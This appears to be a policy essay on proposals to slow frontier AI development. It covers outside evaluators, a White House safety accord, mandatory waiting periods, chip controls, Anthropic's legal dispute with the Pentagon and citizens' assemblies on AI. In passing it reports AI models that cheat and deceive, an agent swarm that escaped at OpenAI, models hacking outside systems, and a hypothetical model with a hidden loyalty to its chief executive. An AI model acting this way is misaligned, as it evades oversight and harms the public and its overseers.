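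Nine days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

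He is not optimistic about the third step. In June he told an interviewer that a pause would work only if every relevant developer joined, including those in rival countries, and others could verify it. He did not think China would act responsibly during a pause, but said that "we should be willing to at least try", according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*.

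Amodei supports slowing down now because he believes researchers can make good use of the time. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying those models to learn how to control powerful AI, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models sometimes cheat and deceive, so researchers can study why and test remedies. He also thinks the danger is closer, and warns that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that escaped at OpenAI could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

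His comparison with bacteria is reasonable for experiments on a model's behaviour but less convincing for other uses of a pause. The 2023 letter also called for new regulators and shared safety rules, and governments could have started on those without waiting for better models.

### A coalition that shares chips

Amodei had described the foreign policy behind this plan in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would freely share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and work together to deny both to adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another against AI-enabled attacks and spread AI's economic benefits among themselves.

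Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home. Countries that are not natural allies could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes that the whole world eventually would. Membership is meant to be valuable enough that governments give up some forms of repression to get it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) separately argued that month that democracies should cooperate on AI infrastructure and that they have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

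Chip controls matter to the pace of development because a country can protect its lead by going faster or by slowing its rival. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making its own AI safe.

A simple calculation shows how the two policies fit together. Suppose the United States is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $u$ of its full speed, while China advances at a fraction $c$ of that same full speed. If $c$ is greater than $u$, the American lead lasts

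$$\frac{L}{c-u}$$

months, and by the time it runs out, American models are arriving later than they otherwise would have by

$$\frac{L(1-u)}{c-u}$$

months. With a six-month lead, this gives:

| China's speed | American speed | Lead runs out after | Time gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 30 months | 6 months |
| 100% | 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 80% | 60 months | 12 months |
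| 90% | 50% | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 80% | Never | 1 month in every 5 |

If China keeps going at full speed, the United States can gain no more time than its current lead, however sharply it slows down. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but by his own estimate American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. So his plan probably depends on Chinese developers slowing down too, because they lack chips or because they have fewer new American models to learn from. This reasoning assumes steady rates of progress, which is unrealistic if AI keeps accelerating research.

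### The White House accord

The federal government's first response was voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

1. Companies monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and make sure they don't hack into other systems.
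2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives reports from the auditors.

None of the four limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

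The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second and fourth commitments are meant to prevent this by making someone responsible for fixing problems and giving the board its own source of information. But the accord sets no penalty for executives who ignore the auditors too.

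### Waiting periods

On 30 November Amodei proposed turning some of these promises into law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release or its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States could still pass stronger laws in most areas.

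The most novel part is the waiting period, a required delay before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Companies already use AI for routine work such as writing code to filter training data. Amodei doesn't object to that, but he thinks it would be dangerous for models to design their own successors without human intervention or understanding. A delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days would give people time to examine each model before it influenced the next one, and an agency could make the delay much longer.

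The effect of a wait builds up from one model to the next. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, so a company would need four months to build the next model, then two, then one. Under a two-month waiting period, it has to start each project with the older model, at half the speed:

| Model | Arrives without a wait | Arrives with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | Month 4 | Month 5 |
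| Second | Month 6 | Month 8 |
| Third | Month 7 | Month 10 |

The wait adds only one month to each project, because research continues while the new model is off limits. But the delays add up, so the third model arrives three months late. The wait makes the first project a quarter longer and the last one twice as long, so it slows development most when AI is accelerating fastest.

The AI Futures Project used a much more detailed computer model to estimate the effect. Lifland reports these median delays:

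| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The results vary widely around these medians. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

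Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It applies to each new Anthropic model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait continues for as long as AI is automating AI research. If Anthropic's rivals don't wait, one of them could move ahead and reach these milestones on its own schedule.

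Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. He called the delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the
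 true figure is slightly higher. One likely reason the estimate is so much shorter than six weeks is that Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pause slowed Anthropic's work. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend those weeks refining the results, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could answer the question more reliably if the company let them publish what they found.

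### Is it a gift to China?

Trump answered Amodei's September essay by posting that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either. He writes that developers around the world downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, and that poorer countries are coming to depend on Chinese AI. A company can't withdraw an open-weight model after publishing it, so rules that require developers to recall dangerous models would discourage Americans from competing.

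Leavy has a point about the strongest open-weight models. But the mandatory testing Amodei proposed in June would apply only above a compute threshold, so American companies could keep publishing smaller ones. China also took the lead in open-weight models while American companies were developing AI as fast as they could. The American companies fell behind in this area largely because they kept their best models private, which they would probably do with or without a slowdown.

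On the race to superintelligence, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and can hold China back in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says he supports three bills in Congress to tighten chip controls. Critics think such controls backfire. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the 2022 restrictions led Beijing to spend billions on its own chip industry, which is now a serious competitor. That could make the controls useless in the long run. But if Chinese planners are right that catching up will take about ten years, the controls should still work long enough to support a slowdown of a year or two.

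Lifland estimates that if only American companies observed a 60-to-90-day waiting period, they would lose about two months of their roughly six-month lead by the time AI research was fully automated, and three and a half to five months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. They would probably still be ahead, but with little margin for error.

### Is it too little?

Lifland thinks even the longer waiting period is far too short. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help, so he prioritizes an agreement with China.

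Amodei agrees that the United States should seek a deal with China, and he welcomed the September agreement on a hotline for AI incidents. But he appears to think that careful American companies could make the risks very small even without a broader deal. He gives little evidence for this, and nobody knows how long the necessary research will take. A slowdown no longer than the American lead might be nearly enough if the research takes one year, but if it takes ten, the slowdown would make only a small difference unless China joined.

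Lifland also prefers a different method of pacing. Amodei would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match. Lifland's group would cap how much compute companies may use for AI research. Lifland expects Amodei's approach to lead inevitably to arguments about whether a particular model is safe enough, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. A compute cap would avoid some of those arguments.

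### Would it protect the biggest companies?

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants to slow down because it is ahead. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls "the frontier" a phrase that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Testing, audits and embedded evaluators cost a large company little compared with its revenue, but they could deter a newcomer about to reach the frontier. If the leading companies agreed on how fast to go, they could also become a cartel and choose limits that suited them.

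The waiting period is a poor example of this problem. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company that is catching up wouldn't have to wait. While the leader's newest model is off limits for research, its competitors can close the gap. The compute threshold for testing would also exempt most small developers, but not a newcomer that tried to compete directly with Anthropic or OpenAI.

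Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a stronger objection to the voluntary version. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks obey those supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power behind it. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. The laws Amodei proposed in November would answer the first objection, if Congress passed them, by giving the government power to block a model.

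### Would the coalition make a global agreement harder?

The Toda Peace Institute article says that a closed group of states would struggle to verify what happens outside it, where some of the greatest risks may be. It also says that countries are less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. An engineered disease or an AI system that had escaped human control would threaten members and non-members alike. The article contrasts the coalition with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was designed for rivals as well as friends. The Decoder, a technology news site, called Amodei's proposal "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

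China's reaction in September supports this objection, since its commentators attacked the chip controls in particular. Bauschard asks how China would respond if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expects its rival to use any agreement to pull further ahead has little reason to let in inspectors.

Amodei's supporters could answer that chips give democracies something to bargain with. China has more reason to accept inspections if it gets access to advanced chips in return, and no reason to make concessions for access it already has. The bargain works only if the United States is willing to relax its chip controls as part of a deal. If it would keep them whatever China does, they slow China down but give it no incentive to cooperate.

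The ban on AI repression also means that China's government couldn't join without giving up surveillance and censorship that it relies on to stay in power. It might accept limits on training dangerous models, but it is very unlikely to dismantle the policing system in Xinjiang in exchange for chips. Democracies would therefore need a separate agreement with China that covered only safety, and it would do nothing for people living under Chinese surveillance.

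The ban could do more good in countries that need foreign chips and depend less on AI to control their people. Its first serious test would probably be a friendly autocracy such as the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are already building a huge data centre. Excluding the country would cost those companies money and might push it towards Chinese suppliers. If the coalition admitted it even though it hadn't changed how it treats its critics, other governments would conclude that the condition was negotiable. Members would also have to apply the rule to themselves, including the United States, where police have used networks of number-plate cameras to watch protesters.

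## Democratic control over AI: legal limits and public deliberation

A democracy that asks other countries to give up AI-powered repression needs laws against it at home. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed four such laws for the United States, all of which would apply regardless of how fast AI develops. They cover what governments may do with AI but don't specify who should decide how quickly companies build it.

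### Four limits on the state

Amodei wants fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. A judge or legal review panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate authority, or both. Human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and these measures would replace that check when soldiers are no longer involved.

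A court could act too late, since courts usually wait for someone to bring a case and South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours. The switch would also have to keep working while the government it was meant to restrain held the weapons. The weakness of training is that the weapons would have to decide which to obey if a president and a court each claimed to be the lawful authority.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower set of draft rules in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they select targets. It would also forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. These rules leave control with commanders and operators, so they would protect better against malfunctions than against a president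 who gave an illegal order. The Pentagon office that would test the weapons faced a two-thirds cut in that year's budget request.

Amodei would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, ideally by the police as well as the army. He accepts that democracies may need them against foreign enemies, so the weapons would exist, and a ruler willing to break the law could use them against the public. The ban's effect would also depend largely on how the law defined "fully". Israeli analysts in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds approving each target, a pace at which one operator could approve 180 an hour. A law that counted this as human control would permit weapons that operate almost autonomously.

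Amodei's third proposal is to stop US agencies from buying personal data that people have shared with private companies. Agencies can analyse this data in bulk, and AI can infer far more from it than human analysts could. But agencies also get a lot of data without buying it, such as number-plate records from private cameras and banks' reports on suspicious transactions. An agency might also pay a contractor for a list of suspicious people without buying the data behind it, unless the law covered that too.

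Finally, anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use against them. Otherwise officials could overwhelm people with more arguments and evidence than an ordinary lawyer would have time to answer. Even if both sides had equally capable AI, the government would still have an advantage because it would have the files and could afford to run many more copies. The right also wouldn't help people who don't know an agency is watching them or who have no independent court to appeal to.

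Amodei thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust entirely to either governments or companies. He proposed mandatory tests for companies that cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model only on those grounds. The narrow scope is meant to stop officials from favouring their friends or punishing critics. But a company could sell the police a system for tracking protesters without failing any of the tests. A model with a hidden loyalty to the company's chief executive would fail only if the testers looked for such loyalties and counted them as loss of control. Amodei also wants companies to divide power internally. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is meant to hold the company to its mission but whose members the public doesn't elect.

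### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Two of these dangers, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, were already at the centre of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of how it began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

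On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

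Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It said it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's parameters and safeguards. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael said this raised doubts about whether the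 company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defended the Pentagon in court and after Lin's ruling. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

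Each designation went to a different court, and the two courts reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law in question | An adversary who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so as to deny its use |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
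| Outcome | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation |

The different definitions explain part of the conflict. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority applied the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each version of Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the Pentagon would need new versions, so the company's inability to interfere with old ones was not enough.

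The two courts do disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government also kept discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

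The appeals court relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon acted against the company only when contract negotiations broke down.

Both explanations are probably partly true. The timing suggests that the refusal set off the government's response. But the Pentagon only had to buy from someone else if a supplier rejected a contract term. The order to every other agency, and the attempt to stop contractors from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic, look much more like punishment.

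Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the appeals court. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, but not a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

The majority's reading could also affect Amodei's first proposal. A company that trained a weapon to obey a court order over a commander's order would be building a product that sometimes denied its function to the military. A hostile Secretary could call that a supply chain risk, however good the company's reasons. Congress could prevent this by requiring such training in every autonomous weapon the military buys.

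On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

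Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect the public only a little. The two restrictions were contractual promises, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing whether the Pentagon kept them. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of its break with Anthropic.

Limits set by Congress would be much stronger than limits set by suppliers. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" lets the Pentagon analyse bulk data about Americans because the law allows agencies to buy it. If Congress closed that loophole, the same wording would prohibit the analysis for every supplier. The Pentagon has a good argument that unelected executives shouldn't decide how an army operates, but that is a reason for Congress to set the limits. Until it does, a supplier's refusal is one of the few obstacles to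 such uses, and the government has shown that refusing can be very expensive.

### Who should set the pace?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Karpf has very different politics but makes a similar complaint about the pace of AI. He believes Amodei is sincere, but expects him to revise any proposal that hinders Anthropic.

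Karpf doubts embedded evaluators because of who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, many will hope to be hired by the company they are checking. If they earn as much as its staff, he expects the money to come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce rules aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

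Amodei has also called for binding laws, but these would not remove the conflict of interest, because the companies know the most about their models and can spend heavily to influence how legislators write the rules.

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll published in October, found that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. The questions differ, so the two results don't show a trend.

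These polls are good evidence that the public does not want companies to race to build better models, but much weaker evidence for any particular policy. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want a six-month pause, a permanent ban or just fewer chatbots at work. If half of the 64 per cent changed their minds on hearing that China would continue, support for a unilateral slowdown would be only 32 per cent. Finding out which policies have public support would require giving people the arguments and time to consider them.

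### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly tries to do this with a small group that resembles the whole population. Organisers typically invite thousands of randomly chosen households. They then draw lots among those who accept to form a group that matches the population on age, sex, education, region and sometimes political opinion. The members hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, question them, and discuss the issue in small groups with trained facilitators. At the end they vote on recommendations, which often need much more than a bare majority to pass.

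The group's size limits what its vote can say about everyone else. If a share $p$ of a random group of $n$ people supports a proposal, the usual margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 people who split evenly, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. A vote of 52 to 48 is therefore almost no evidence of which side the public would take after the same discussions, while a vote of 80 to 20 is strong evidence. The real uncertainty is larger, because people who spend several weekends discussing AI probably differ from those who ignore the invitation.

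### What public input has changed

The best-known attempt to put public opinion into an AI model skipped most of these steps. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's but cannot reply. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

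Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike. The researchers then looked for statements that had support in every group. They scored each statement by multiplying the groups' approval rates, which favours broad agreement over the wishes of a large majority. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. If 99 per cent of the large group and 30 per cent of the small one like a statement, it has 85 per cent approval overall but scores only 0.30. A statement that 80 per cent of each group likes scores 0.64.

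The researchers turned the successful statements into a "constitution", a list of written principles. A model compared possible answers and picked the one that fitted the principles better, and the researchers trained the new model on those choices. About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible. The model trained on this list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories tested, and did equally well at language and mathematics.

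The exercise had little practical effect. Anthropic kept its own constitution, and when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic also set the question, asking participants how a chatbot should behave but not whether the company should build more capable models, or how fast.

Another experiment used AI to help people discuss politics with one another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group in Britain wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The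 members then criticised the most promising drafts, and the system wrote a revised version.

More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The results were similar in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. But the human mediators were other participants, so the experiments don't show that the machine outperforms professional mediators. The machine also worked only from what people wrote and did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The project was research and was not tied to any actual decision.

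Governments have run exercises closer to real decisions. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, invited 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI over three weekends. They presented their recommendations that spring, after EU negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, so the panel could influence only later decisions.

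Taiwan's exercise came at a better time. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and brought about 450 people together online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to impersonate celebrities. The participants supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements, and in July parliament passed a law requiring this. Officials already wanted to act against fraud, so the law might have passed anyway. But the exercise gave them evidence that ordinary people would accept tougher rules, on a subject where platforms could have accused the government of censorship.

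### Too slow, powerless or easy to capture?

An assembly could set rules for AI in advance, such as which discoveries about a model should trigger a delay, or how much of a lead over China the country should be willing to give up for safety. It can't review every new model, and Belgium's experience supports the objection that deliberation can't keep up with AI. But three weekends of meetings would fit inside the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei has proposed, if organisers had already recruited the members. Taiwan went from discussion to law in about four months, faster than Congress has moved on AI.

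The objection that assemblies only give advice is harder to answer. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron set up a convention of 150 randomly chosen citizens on climate policy and promised to pass on their proposals "without a filter". They asked for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks pending an assessment of their effects on health and the climate. The government auctioned the 5G frequencies anyway and dropped or weakened many of the other proposals. A government that wanted to win an AI race could treat a call for a pause the same way.

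In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. A parliamentary committee took up the issue, and in 2018 the government held a referendum in which 66 per cent voted to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly had no more legal power than the French convention, but its work led to a vote that politicians could not ignore. An assembly on the pace of AI development would need a similar way to force a decision, such as a deadline for parliament to vote on its recommendations. It still couldn't bind China, so it could only choose between domestic policies or tell negotiators what the public would accept.

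Random selection makes it hard for a company to capture an assembly by cultivating its members, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. A company could more easily influence the question or the choice of experts. Whoever writes the question can leave out the option of stopping, as Anthropic's exercise did, and whoever picks the experts can make one side sound foolish. A slight bias in how an AI mediator summarises opinions could also shift hundreds of discussions in the same direction and be hard for any single group to notice. An assembly on AI should therefore not depend on a mediator built by a company whose products it is discussing. Organisers could have several models, and some human mediators, summarise the same discussion and publish the differences.

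Rulers can also capture public deliberation. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2005 experiment in the Chinese township of Zeguo, where a random sample of 235 residents ranked 30 possible building projects after a day of discussion. The local government built their top 12, with sewage treatment ranked high. The residents got better public works, and the officials learned what people wanted, which is usually hard to discover under authoritarian rule. But residents could not use the process to remove those officials or to put questions on the agenda that the Communist Party did not want raised.
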